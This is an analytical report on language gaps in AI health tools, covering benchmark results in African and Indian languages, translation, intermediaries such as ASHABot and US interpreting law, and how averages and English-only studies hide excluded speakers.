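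Speakers of many other African languages probably fare worse. When Yang and colleagues tested 56 models, most from 2025 or earlier, nearly all did markedly worse in Yoruba and Wolof as well as in Swahili and Zulu. The best model averaged about 77% accuracy across 12 languages. The strongest 2026 models may have improved in Yoruba as they did in Zulu, but *HealMed* doesn't include Yoruba.

Search is also weaker in these languages, so a chatbot that looks up documents before answering could use the wrong one even if it is fluent in the language. *AfrIFact* (2026) measures how well software finds the right health document, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting it near the top of the first ten results. One search model adapted for African languages scored 0.59 in English and averaged 0.42 across ten African languages, including 0.53 in Swahili and 0.30 in Yoruba.

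### Indian languages

Evidence for Indian languages is thinner, although they have many more speakers than Zulu does. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) created conversations between an AI therapist and invented patients, then asked five models which of two patients was more depressed. GPT-4o mini was right 95% of the time in English, 92% in Bengali and 88% in Hindi. Small downloadable models did far worse in the Indian languages. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 98% in English, 67% in Hindi and 63% in Bengali, and Llama 3 scored 45% in Bengali, below the 50% expected from guessing.

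A model wrote the conversations separately in each language, so the invented Bengali patients may have described their depression less clearly, and Xu and Abdullah can't tell how much of the gap is due to the judges. The mistakes in Bengali were serious, though. Nearly all of the small models' errors in English confused patients in the same band of severity, whereas most of their errors in Bengali confused patients in different bands, such as mild and severe. This was true of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and less so of Llama 3.

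Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses*, asked three chatbots questions about pregnancy in different languages. Gemini gave the most accurate and coherent answers in Telugu. That helps a Telugu speaker choose a chatbot, but doesn't show that the Telugu answers are as good as the English ones.

On present evidence, the best models work nearly as well in German, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese as in English, and a little less well in Japanese and Thai. They also work nearly as well in Swahili as in English, but the downloadable models that *HealMed* tested do not. At most one or two models work as well in Zulu as in English. Judging by GPT-4o mini, the best models probably work nearly as well in Hindi and Bengali as in English, but nobody has tested those languages in the way *HealMed* tested Zulu.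 For Yoruba, Wolof, Igbo, Hausa and most of the world's other languages, a large gap is the safer assumption.

### Translating the question into English first

If a model works better in English, a user can translate a question into English and translate the answer back. A developer can also build this into the tool, so that the patient sees only her own language. This helps only if translation lowers the quality of the answers less than using the model directly in the patient's language would.

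The exam scores in the table above suggest that translating questions into English first is useful mainly for weaker models, and may do harm with the best ones. Qwen3 got 89% in English and 36% in Zulu. Even if translation ruined half of the questions, and the model got all of those wrong, it would still get about 45% right. Gemini 3 Flash got 95% in English and 92% in Zulu, so translation would help only if it ruined fewer than 3% of questions. This may be why *Better to Ask in English* was good advice in 2023 and is less so now. The advice also fails for some current tools, such as the chatbot Perplexity, which did well in Bhanusree and colleagues' test when the question was in Telugu.

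Medical translation itself is now good. *ArogyaSutra* (2026), a project on medical reasoning in Indian languages, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate medical questions into seven Indian languages, then had them translated back into English and compared with the originals. They scored 0.93 to 0.94 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. Such a measure can miss small but dangerous changes, since software that compares whole sentences treats "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" as having much the same meaning. Medical practitioners therefore also checked a fifth of the translated test questions.

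The *HealMed* experts rated machine translations at 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy in Swahili and 4.6 in Zulu. They changed about 1% of the words in the Zulu questions, yet the models' measured accuracy rose or fell by almost 6 points on average, depending on the set of questions. Some of this change is noise from small sets of questions, but a single wrong word can also change which answer is correct.

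These studies all translated clear English exam questions into other languages. A patient might quickly type something like "my head has been going round since the new tablets" in a mixture of two languages, and this has to be translated into English. The studies don't measure this harder task. Translation also can't add information that the English answer lacks. For example, someone in Lagos who gets a perfect Yoruba translation of American advice may read about a drug that no local pharmacy sells.

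### Training on more languages

Training on medical data in many languages improves the model itself. Yang and colleagues built a collection of more than 800,000 medical questions and other items in 20 languages, mostly by machine translation, and trained small models on it. The models' performance rose by nearly 40% on average and, in some cases, more than tripled in low-resource languages. The gain is relative, so a model that got 40% of answers right would reach about 56%, still well below the companies' best models. The models can run on an ordinary computer, which would suit a clinic with an unreliable internet connection.

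The gain probably overstates what patients would notice, because the test questions came from the same exam collections as the training material, and part of the improvement could be familiarity with the format. Extra medical training in a few big languages is not enough either. The three specialised medical models in *HealMed* scored 14 to 21 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages, a wider gap than in any of the companies' general models.

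Developers also have to choose which languages to add. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a study of what models know about Nigeria, lists two adaptations of Meta's Llama 3 model. Jacaranda Health, a charity that works on maternal health in Kenya, trained one of them further on Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu, Yoruba and Hausa, but not Igbo, which has about 30 million speakers. The other, N-ATLaS, covers Igbo and has about 200,000 training examples for each of three Nigerian languages. That is a modest amount for AI training, so the main obstacle for a language of Igbo's size is probably funding. For a language with 50,000 speakers and few written texts, finding the examples would also be difficult.

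### Voice tools for people who read little

Translation and training don't help people who can't read the reply. *Development and feasibility testing of an artificially intelligent chatbot* describes Bablibot, a chatbot that answered parents' questions about childhood vaccines in a local language in Pakistan. Parents used it a lot and liked it. But Bablibot worked by text, and roughly two in five adults in Pakistan can't read, so its users were the parents who could. Their satisfaction doesn't show whether it would suit parents who can't read, whose children may well be less likely to be vaccinated.

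Voice input helps people who can read their language but find its script slow to type on a phone. It also helps people who can't read, though they need spoken answers too. But people can't skim a spoken answer for the dose or show it to a pharmacist, and a woman who shares a small house may not want to ask about contraception aloud. Developers can reduce the risk of misheard numbers by having the tool repeat the drug and dose and wait for the caller to confirm them.

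The case for voice tools rests mostly on this reasoning. Barbonus, Bazoge, Wu, Yang and their colleagues all tested text, as *HealMed* does. A voice tool can also mishear the question, so a text score of 93% in Swahili is an upper limit for it. A useful study would have people with little schooling describe their symptoms to the tool, and compare its advice with what it gives when a nurse types the question for them.

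### Bhashini and other public platforms

Bhashini, the Indian government's language-AI programme, offers translation and speech software for India's main languages, which app developers and government departments can build into their own services. The idea is that the state pays for each language once and every developer can use the software. Otherwise, a small company that wanted to offer a symptom checker in Odia would have to pay for translation, speech recognition and a synthetic voice itself.

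Bhashini also has an agreement that extends its use to health. This could help people whom commercial chatbots neglect, because a public health service has reasons to support Santali or Bodo that a company seeking subscribers doesn't. But the agreement doesn't show that the software is accurate enough for medical use. A general translation system that works well for railway timetables may still mistranslate a drug interaction, and tools built on the same platform share its errors. The government could settle the matter by publishing error rates for drug names, doses and symptoms in each language, measured on recordings from villages as well as cities.

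A platform could also combine the other remedies. For a caller speaking Odia, it could transcribe the speech, translate it into English, have a strong model answer, then translate the reply back and read it aloud. If speech recognition, both translations and the medical answer were each right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right only 81% of the time. A model that handled Odia speech directly would have fewer steps that could fail, but developers would need enough recordings to train one.

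### People these remedies miss

Speakers of dialects are easy to overlook because they count as speakers of a supported language. India's 2011 census, for example, counted about 50 million Bhojpuri speakers under Hindi. A tool may handle standard Hindi very well and still misunderstand a Bhojpuri speaker describing a stomach complaint, and an accuracy score for Hindi would not reflect the failure.

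Voice tools don't help deaf people who use a sign language. Many of them learned their country's written language as a second language, so long text answers may also be hard for them, even where hearing people can use a chatbot in their mother tongue.

People who use a free, old or small model may get much worse answers than the published results for the best models suggest. On the exam questions above, Gemini 3 Flash was right more than twice as often in Zulu as Llama 3.3. A Zulu speaker using an app built on Llama 3.3 could not tell from the language or the screen which kind of model it used. Warnings are little use if they appear only in English, so developers would need to test each language and state in that language how reliable the answers are.

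## When someone else supplies the English

A woman who speaks only Hindi can benefit from an English-only tool if her doctor reads English and uses it for her. The person typing the question is often not the person who is ill, and only the person typing needs to know the tool's language. Someone who uses a tool for a person who can't is called an intermediary, and is usually a clinician, a health worker or a relative.

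How many people an English-only tool can help in this way depends on how English speakers are spread across households. Suppose 10% of a country speaks English and everyone lives in a household of five. If English speakers were scattered at random, 41% of people would live in a household with at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). If either all five members of a household spoke English or none did, the figure would be 10%. India's figure must lie somewhere in between, because children who have been to school often live with parents who haven't, but English speakers are also concentrated in richer families.

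### Doctors, nurses, health workers and relatives

Indian medical colleges teach mostly in English, so a doctor in Jaipur can ask about symptoms in Hindi, question an AI clinical assistant in English and explain the answer in Hindi. The patient's English doesn't matter in this case, but it does if the doctor and patient don't share a language. It also matters if the assistant works from a recording of the consultation, because the software then has to understand the patient's Hindi.

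Kenya is a useful test because clinicians there keep notes in English and often talk to patients in Swahili. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published a study of an assistant that checked clinicians' notes during nearly 40,000 visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The difference in how the two groups' patients felt afterwards was small enough to be due to chance. Many people in Nairobi speak English, so the results may not carry over to clinics where few patients do.

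Nurses and village health workers usually know less English than doctors. India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who visit homes to advise on pregnancy, vaccination and newborn care. They get three to four weeks of initial training, while the nurse-midwives who supervise them get 18 months (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024, *ASHABot*). Among people with a tenth-grade education, as some ASHAs have, only about 6% spoke fluent English in 2005. An English-only assistant would therefore be much more helpful to patients who see a doctor than to those whose nearest source of advice is an ASHA, who probably need the help more.

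The same problem probably arises in other countries. Ramjee and colleagues describe an app that Taylor and colleagues built for community health workers in Malawi and tested only in focus groups. They also describe a Nigerian system, by McPeak and colleagues, that gives a second opinion on a health worker's notes but can't answer follow-up questions. English is an official language in both countries, but some health workers would no doubt find it easier to question a chatbot in Chichewa or Hausa.

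Relatives vary most in skill. A student can type his grandmother's symptoms into ChatGPT in English and read her the answer in Bhojpuri, but he may not know the medical words in either language, and he has no training to help him notice a dangerous answer. Families with a fluent English speaker also tend to have more money and schooling, so help from relatives, like English itself, is more common among better-off and better-educated people.

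### Health workers' tools in India

ASHABot avoids most of this problem because the health worker doesn't need English. Khushi Baby, a charity in Rajasthan, built it with technology from Microsoft Research and launched it in early 2024 on WhatsApp, which many ASHAs already used. An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi. The software searches a library of government manuals and other documents that doctors have checked, and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. The ASHA receives the answer as text and a voice message.

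If the library doesn't cover the question, the software notifies the ASHA and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. GPT-4 combines their replies into one answer and follows the majority if they disagree. The software asks more nurse-midwives if there is a tie or fewer than three send a relevant reply. Doctors approve these answers before the team adds them to the library.

The software still used English, translating each Hindi question before searching. In the pilot, it translated the job title *Asha* as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi, and then found no answer. When the team tested the questions on GPT-4, 32 went unanswered in the original Hindi, 35 in English translation, and 32 with both versions together. The team decided to use both versions, although translation alone brought no benefit. The software also often transcribed the spoken word "Antara", the name of an injectable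 contraceptive, as "Anna", so the team gave it a short dictionary of such words.

Khushi Baby's field workers asked 374 questions in the pilot and judged the answers themselves:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | 73% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | 5% |
| Inaccurate | 9 | 2% |
| "I don't know" | 75 | 20% |

Of the 299 questions answered, only nine (3%) got wrong answers, three of them because the government's own documents were inconsistent, for example giving conflicting doses. Leaving a fifth of questions unanswered seems a reasonable tradeoff for so few errors, as long as a nurse-midwife replies soon. But field workers are not doctors and may have missed some mistakes.

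Ramjee and colleagues then gave ASHABot to 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan for two months, and interviewed them afterwards. The ASHAs used it to ask basic or sensitive questions that they hesitated to put to a supervisor. They generally trusted the answers, partly because the bot's replies made clear when it had no answer. Most of the nurse-midwives learned something from answering the forwarded questions, but they worried about the extra work and about being blamed for a wrong answer. The ASHAs' trust also has a downside, because earlier research that Ramjee and colleagues cite found that ASHAs tend to rely on AI too much.

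The service has grown since. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* reports 869 ASHAs using the bot and more than 24,000 messages, all in the Udaipur district. It also lists English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English, among the bot's languages. Each ASHA serves about 1,000 people, so a count of users leaves out nearly all of the roughly 870,000 people those ASHAs look after. But 24,000 messages is only about one for every 36 of those people, so most of them have probably not benefited from the bot yet.

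Microsoft's evidence that there is "no question the technology works" is the level of use and a few stories. In one, a woman who wasn't pregnant had missed her period for two months, and the bot's answer gave the ASHA the confidence to tell her that she had nothing to worry about. The reassurance was probably right, but some causes of missed periods need a doctor. To find out whether ASHABot improves health, researchers would have to compare patients whose ASHAs have it with patients whose ASHAs don't.

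Some health workers can't easily read an answer even in their own language. The designers of SMARThealth Pregnancy, a chatbot about pregnancy and the months after birth, added voice input in local languages and a button that reads each answer aloud. *Inclusive AI Design in Action*, from the George Institute for Global Health, describes how the institute's researchers planned the chatbot with community health workers from Haryana and Telangana, two very different states, and chose workers with varied digital skills. They collected questions the workers often met, on topics including anaemia, blood pressure, violence at home and families' preference for sons. Clinicians from both states reviewed the answers. The account covers only the design, so the effect on mothers is unknown.

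A third Indian chatbot has no intermediary. Azra Ismail of Emory University in the United States developed it with the Myna Mahila Foundation, an Indian women's health charity, to answer women's questions about contraception, pregnancy and safe sex. According to Emory Healthcare's *Women using AI chatbots in India* (2025), many users speak Hindi but type their questions in English, so the chatbot supports Hinglish. Health workers helped refine the questions, which the team then tested with 3,000 women. A larger trial was planned.

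The Emory chatbot suits women who can type but don't want to discuss contraception with a neighbour. A woman who can't read would do better with an ASHA and a voice message. India probably needs both kinds of tool, and neither requires fluent English.

### AI translation and interpreting in US care

In the United States, the clinician usually speaks English, but the patient may not. An interpreter can then help them talk, and a translator can handle documents. Good interpreting seems to improve care. Karliner and colleagues (2017) found that after one hospital made interpreters easier to reach, fewer of its patients with limited English proficiency (LEP) were readmitted. They estimated the net saving at $161,404 a month.

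Interpreters are expensive and often scarce. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a report for the California Health Care Foundation, puts the typical price of phone interpreting at $2 to $5 a minute, or $40 to $100 for a 20-minute appointment. Contra Costa Health, a county system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages. Its staff have seen patients in the emergency room and in labour whose languages even the outside phone service could not cover, so the alternative to AI is sometimes no interpreter.

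Families and doctors already use AI to fill gaps in language services. *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 clinicians and 20 caregivers of children, who spoke 11 languages other than English between them. A Spanish speaker photographed her daughter's medicine instructions and used Google Translate to find the dose. A Pashto speaker used the same app when her daughter had severe tooth pain and nobody could find an interpreter. A doctor in intensive care switched to it several times because the phone interpreters were hard to hear or gave answers that made no sense.

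Both groups worried about accuracy, privacy and the loss of human contact. One Mandarin speaker called AI cold and humans warm, but thought some people might talk more freely about a sensitive subject with no third person listening. She also said she couldn't tell whether a translation was accurate, a problem that better software won't remove. The interviews took place in 2024 and mostly concerned Google Translate, so the complaints about quality may be out of date.

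The accuracy of AI translation depends heavily on the language. Public Health Post's *When AI Translations Fall Short* summarises a test in which Martos and colleagues had AI translate discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional interpreters scored the AI's translations and professional ones for fluency, accuracy, meaning and how much any errors could affect care. There was no notable difference in Spanish, but the AI did worse in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Martos and colleagues suspect that Spanish was easier because its sentence structure is closer to English. A shortage of training text might explain the Somali result, but not the Chinese one.

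Lopez Vera (2026), in the opinion article *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, cites reviews in which software translated reasonably well from English but much less accurately into English, especially from non-European languages. Patients' descriptions of their symptoms would therefore be more prone to error than the instructions they receive. Lopez Vera gives the invented example of a patient whose idiom for tightness in the chest is translated as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", so the doctor delays further tests. A human interpreter could have asked what the patient meant. Software could be made to ask too, so the weakness may not be permanent.

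Hospitals can have staff check written translations before patients see them. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where about 70% of patients speak Spanish, interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating one patient's discharge papers. They now correct a draft by Jaide Health's software in five to ten minutes. They rated more than 99% of the Spanish summaries medically acceptable, but Jaide ran that evaluation, and Spanish is the easiest case. Staff can't check live interpreting this way because the patient hears the words immediately. Asian Health Services, a clinic group in Oakland that serves patients in 14 languages, uses AI for documents and leaves all interpreting to people.

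Accurate translation solves only part of the problem. For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators, who help Spanish-speaking patients through the US health system by going to appointments with them, interpreting or teaching them to use a phone. The interviews included six short picture stories in which patients used AI to prepare for a visit or to understand a doctor. The navigators said that patients may read little in any language, have unreliable internet access or fear giving personal details to an app. They thought AI could help explain and translate, but worried that it would spread false information and reduce contact with people.

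The researchers chose navigators partly to avoid taking information from patients and giving little in return. But navigators may overrate the value of navigators' help, and they meet only patients who have found a navigator. The stories were also imaginary, so the study shows what navigators expect of AI, not how patients use it.

### What US law requires

Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act and Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act ban discrimination by national origin in health programmes that receive federal money. Regulators treat language as part of national origin. According to *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), the laws cover virtually all hospitals, clinics and insurers. They probably don't cover a company whose chatbot people use at home, unless the company takes federal money or a hospital supplies the chatbot.

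A Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule that took effect in July 2024 sets out the details of Section 1557. Its current text, in the online federal code (eCFR) under *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires providers to take reasonable steps to give each person with limited English proficiency (LEP) meaningful access to care. Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the person's privacy and ability to decide independently. The duty also covers companions, so the Vietnamese-speaking mother of an English-speaking child has a right to an interpreter.

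The rule limits who, or what, may supply the language:

| Source of language help | When a provider may rely on it |
|---|---|
| Machine translation of critical, technical or complex text, or where accuracy is essential | Only after a qualified human translator has reviewed it |
| Adult relative or friend | In an emergency until a qualified interpreter is available, or if the patient asks for it in private with a qualified interpreter present |
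| Child | Only in an emergency until a qualified interpreter is available |
| Staff without the right language skills | Never |

A qualified interpreter must know both languages and the medical vocabulary, interpret without adding or omitting anything, and keep the conversation confidential. A doctor who learned some Spanish at school is therefore not allowed to rely on it to explain an operation.

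The rule is less clear about AI. It doesn't define "critical" text, and Haynes quotes a lawyer, Deeana Jang, as saying that each health system has to decide for itself. Children's Hospital Los Angeles has its interpreters review discharge papers, which is surely right, because a wrong dose can kill. A reminder to bring an insurance card is an easier case. Youdelman and de Kervor think the review requirement covers speech as well as text, while Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes an HHS letter that describes machine translation as text-based. The disagreement may matter little for clinic conversations, because the provider must offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpreting is required.

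The language rules were still in force in 2026, though the government had weakened the law around them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin.

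President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language applies only to federal agencies, so it left hospitals' duties unchanged but affected the agencies' own services. The Justice Department withdrew its guidance on helping people with limited English proficiency, then encouraged other agencies to consider English-only services and to save money with AI translation, according to the *Environmental Justice Tracker* of Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

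A larger change came in July 2026, when HHS announced that it would pursue only intentional discrimination under Title VI. Previously, it could also act against policies that looked neutral but harmed one group more than others. For example, a hospital that moved all its bookings to an English-only chatbot would shut out patients who speak only Somali. HHS can still use statistics as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of organisations that care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI.

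The specific duties under Section 1557 don't depend on intent, so the hospital would probably still break the law if it offered Somali speakers no other way to book. But those duties may be open to legal challenge. The Mississippi court struck down the gender-identity provisions because it interpreted Section 1557 in line with Title IX, an older civil rights law. A hospital could ask another court to interpret the language provisions in line with Title VI, which covers only intentional discrimination. How actively HHS enforces the rule may matter more to patients than its wording.

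### What reliance on intermediaries costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. A village woman who wants to ask about contraception has to ask the local ASHA, who may know her mother-in-law. ASHABot lets the ASHA hide what she doesn't know from her supervisor, but it doesn't give the patient similar protection. If the woman uses an app herself, she avoids telling a neighbour but involves a company. Haynes notes that neither Google's free Translate service nor the Translate app on Apple's phones meets US medical privacy rules.

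Relying on an intermediary also takes time. An ASHA can ask ASHABot during a home visit, but a question forwarded to the nurse-midwives may take hours to answer, and the patient may have waited days for the visit. These delays are acceptable for a question about breastfeeding but dangerous for chest pain. In a hospital, a family may have to wait for an interpreter before anyone can explain why their child needs surgery.

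Anyone who retells a patient's words can introduce mistakes. Youdelman and de Kervor cite 35 US malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 involving serious language barriers. Providers didn't use a competent interpreter in 32 of the cases and relied on relatives or friends, including two children, in 12. The researchers picked the cases because of the language barrier, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, but some errors were serious enough to end in damages or settlements. Intermediaries also catch errors. For example, an ASHA who has weighed a baby will notice if the bot's answer assumes a much older one, which the baby's mother might miss.

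An intermediary can also have her own interests. India pays ASHAs by the task, and some payments have been for family planning. Microsoft reports that voice answers about long-acting contraception sometimes help persuade hesitant women to start it. The women may well be glad of the advice, but a woman who can't question the chatbot herself hears answers only to the questions the ASHA chose to ask, so she may never learn about side effects or alternatives.

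Someone who relies on an intermediary loses access when that person leaves. A grandmother whose grandson reads ChatGPT's answers to her has good access while he lives at home. If he takes a job in Mumbai, she can still phone him, but she has to wait until his shift ends, and he can no longer look at a rash for her.

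## How averages and English-only studies hide excluded people

Masking happens when a total, an average or a sample hides a group that it leaves out. Suppose a clinic's app has a five-star rating, but none of the clinic's Somali-speaking patients has managed to open an account. The rating is accurate, but a manager who relies on it won't know that the Somali speakers have a problem. A company or health ministry has to notice who can't use a tool before it can help them by translating the tool, adding voice or training health workers to use it.

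### User totals

In an interview summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users there in February 2026. Singh said the number had doubled since January, but did not give the January figure or the current one.

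India has about 1.45 billion people, so 100 million is about 7% of the population. If the January figure was also near 100 million, India would now have about 200 million weekly users, or 14%, and 1.25 billion people who don't use ChatGPT in a typical week. Some of those people are too young to use it, and others use a different chatbot. *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption* reports that India came 64th in Microsoft's ranking of countries by the share of working-age people who used AI in the second half of 2025. Because India's population is so large, it can rank first by number of users but 64th by share, just as it has many English speakers but a low share of them.

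The doubling of ChatGPT's Indian users from 100 million in February to 200 million doesn't show whether it is reaching Indians who speak no English. If about 149 million Indians speak some English, as the 2011 census share implies, all of February's users could have been English speakers, but not all 200 million could be. That census share may well be out of date, though. Price and schoolwork could also explain much of the growth. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026) reports that India has the most student users of any country and that OpenAI gave Indians who signed up from November 2025 a free year of a cheap paid plan.

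Singh doesn't treat the total as proof of reach. He said that OpenAI is concentrating on Hindi and regional languages, voice features and cheap phones because most of India doesn't use English as its main language. OpenAI could show its progress by publishing its number of Indian users by language.

### Asian Americans in Pew's survey

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 56% of Asian adults in the United States used chatbots for health, compared with 34% of all adults. The Asian figure represents English speakers only, according to a note under Pew's chart. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish, so someone who speaks only Korean or Vietnamese could not take part.

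The missing group is large. Pew Research Center's *English proficiency of the Asian population, 2023* reports that 70% of Asian adults are proficient in English, by the standard used in US figures on limited English proficiency (LEP). Among Asian people aged five and over, 95% of those born in the United States are proficient, compared with 59% of immigrants. The survey probably excluded fewer than three in ten Asian adults, because some of the 30% who aren't proficient could still answer a questionnaire in English.

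Suppose, as the worst case, that it missed the whole 30%. The true figure for all Asian adults then depends on how many of the missing people use chatbots for health:

| Use among the missing 30% | Use among all Asian adults |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Half the rate of English speakers (28%) | 48% |
| Same rate as English speakers (56%) | 56% |

The published figure for Asian adults is probably too high. Adults with limited English tend to have less schooling, and in the same survey, 23% of people with a high school education or less used chatbots for health, compared with 44% of college graduates. But the error could be small, or the figure could even be too low, because chatbots work well in Chinese and people who can't follow a doctor's English have an extra reason to use them. Even in the worst case, Asian adults would still be somewhat more likely than the average American to use chatbots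 for health.

Weighting can't make up for leaving out people who don't speak the survey's language. Pollsters give more weight to the answers of groups that are under-represented in a sample, and Pew Research Center adjusted its Asian sample to match the population on education, the share born abroad and other measures. That makes the answers of an English-speaking immigrant from Vietnam count for more, but they can't stand in for the answers of a neighbour who speaks only Vietnamese.

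Asian adults are roughly 7% of US adults, so lowering their figure from 56% to 48% would reduce the national figure of 34% by only about half a point, well within its margin of error of 1.8 points. Masking is hard to spot because an average can be almost exactly right without showing anything about a group of several million people.

The people the survey missed may also need help more. *Language Barriers and Mental Health Disparities among Chinese Americans* (Zhang, Gao and Williams, 2025) analysed a 2022 survey of nearly 6,500 Chinese Americans, of whom nearly 40% reported limited English. Those who spoke no English reported fair or poor mental health at nearly four times the rate of those who spoke it "very well". Pew Research Center also asked whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for loneliness. Asian adults were unusually positive, with 37% saying chatbots do more to help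 and 25% saying they do more to hurt. Those answers come mostly from people proficient in English, the group that reported better mental health in the 2022 survey.

### Country labels

Researchers who compare countries often assign each one a single language. In their study of low-resource languages, Misra and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from its entry in the *CIA World Factbook*, a US government reference work, and labeled the country based on that language.

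Kenya and Haiti were both labeled high-resource, presumably because the model picked English for Kenya and French for Haiti. Nearly everyone in Haiti speaks Haitian Creole, and only a small minority speak French well. Kenyan schools and courts use English, but most Kenyans speak Swahili or another African language in everyday life. The labels are also inconsistent. Ghana is labeled low-resource, although English is its official language too. Benin is labeled high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire low-resource, although French is the official language of both.

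These errors probably make the measured effect of language too small, because the comparison group includes some countries where most people speak a low-resource language. Misra and colleagues found similar or larger effects with other rules for classifying countries, which fits this explanation. They also acknowledge that many people are multilingual and that data on second languages are often missing.

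The labels would do more damage if funders used them to allocate money. A foundation that paid for local-language health tools only in "low-resource" countries would exclude Haiti. It would also exclude India, which is labeled mid-resource because of Hindi, so millions of Santali speakers there would get no help from it.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the regional averages Microsoft uses for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa can hide excluded people completely. Uganda's figure would be the same even if Ugandans who speak only Luganda were almost entirely shut out of AI.

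### Average scores across languages

Microsoft charts the progress of multilingual AI with one line for English and one for the average of 14 other languages on a test of general knowledge. The 14 include German, French and Chinese, as well as Swahili and Yoruba. If a model scored 90% in 13 of the languages and 62% in Yoruba, the average would be 88%, and a reader would conclude that the model was nearly as good in other languages as in English. The average can also rise while the lowest score falls. A one-point gain in each of the other 13 languages would outweigh a five-point loss in Yoruba.

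In *HealMed*'s medical tests, the gap between English and the eight other languages averages about 9 points, which hides the 29-point gap for Zulu. Weighting each language by its number of speakers would be reasonable for estimating total benefit, but it would make Zulu count for even less.

Averages can also hide differences between two languages that models handle well. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two widely used models in English and Chinese on their attitudes to mental illness and how they judged the severity of depression. Their judgments shifted with the language, so two people with the same symptoms could get different screening results. The researchers recommend auditing such models in several languages before deploying them.

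### Studies that recruit only English speakers

Research on health chatbots has mostly involved English speakers. In *An Integrative Survey on Mental Health Conversational Agents*, Cho, Rai and colleagues (2023) reviewed papers from 2017 to 2022 and recorded the main language of the data or participants in 102 of them. English accounted for 77, or 75%, though they report "over 71%" in the text. Chinese had six and Korean five. Eight other languages, including Spanish and Bengali, had eight papers in total. They list no African languages, and neither Hindi nor Arabic.

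The English share may have fallen since then, because newer models make it easier to build chatbots in other languages. It was lower in the medical papers (70%) than in the computer science papers (80%), which is mildly encouraging because the medical papers were more likely to measure patients' health.

Reviewers can also narrow the evidence by reading only papers in English. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), which covers 92 studies, excluded papers in other languages. So did *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026), although French, Portuguese and Arabic are official languages in much of the continent. The loss may be modest, since many African scientists publish in English, and a paper in English can describe a chatbot in Swahili. But either review would exclude a trial that a Senegalese team published in French.

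Some studies admit only English speakers. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared chatbots' answers with those of therapists, and all its participants were English speakers in the United States. The paper lists this among its limitations.

A larger example is Google's randomised trial of a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment, which ran from November 2025 to May 2026. The trial, reported in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), admitted only English-speaking adults in the United States who used the Google Health app on an Android phone, and excluded people who were pregnant or had a known mental health disorder. Patients with limited English have some of the hardest appointments to prepare for, but the trial provides no evidence about them. The abstract describes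 the participants as "802 U.S. adults" and concludes that such chatbots can safely help patients prepare, without mentioning that participants had to speak English.

Researchers have good reasons to start in English. A team without Vietnamese speakers could miss a dangerous answer in Vietnamese, and it would be wrong to expose patients to that risk. But when a trial has tested only English speakers, it is a mistake to state its conclusion for "patients" in general.

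### Satisfied users and people served

User ratings leave out everyone who never used the tool. Suppose a health department is choosing between two symptom checkers for a district of 100,000 people. Tool A works only in English, and Tool B works in several languages, but a little clumsily.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| People who use it | 8,000 (8%) | 50,000 (50%) |
| Satisfied users | 95% | 80% |
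| People served | 7,600 (7.6%) | 40,000 (40%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 400 | 10,000 |

Tool A has the better rating, and the department will hear 25 times as many complaints about Tool B. But Tool B satisfies more than five times as many people, and it would still satisfy more people than Tool A does if only 16% of its users were satisfied.

Judging developers by ratings can also penalize them for including more people. Suppose the makers of Tool A add Hindi, and 20,000 Hindi speakers start using it, 75% of whom are satisfied. The number of satisfied users rises from 7,600 to 22,600, and nobody is worse off. But the tool's satisfaction rate falls from 95% to 81%, and a manager with a target of 90% would have reason to remove the Hindi version.

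Satisfied users can still get bad advice, so serving more people doesn't settle the choice. If Tool B gave dangerous advice to 2% of its users and Tool A to 0.5%, Tool B would endanger 1,000 people and Tool A 40. The department would have to weigh endangering 960 more people against serving 32,400 more, and it might reasonably insist on a safer version of Tool B first.

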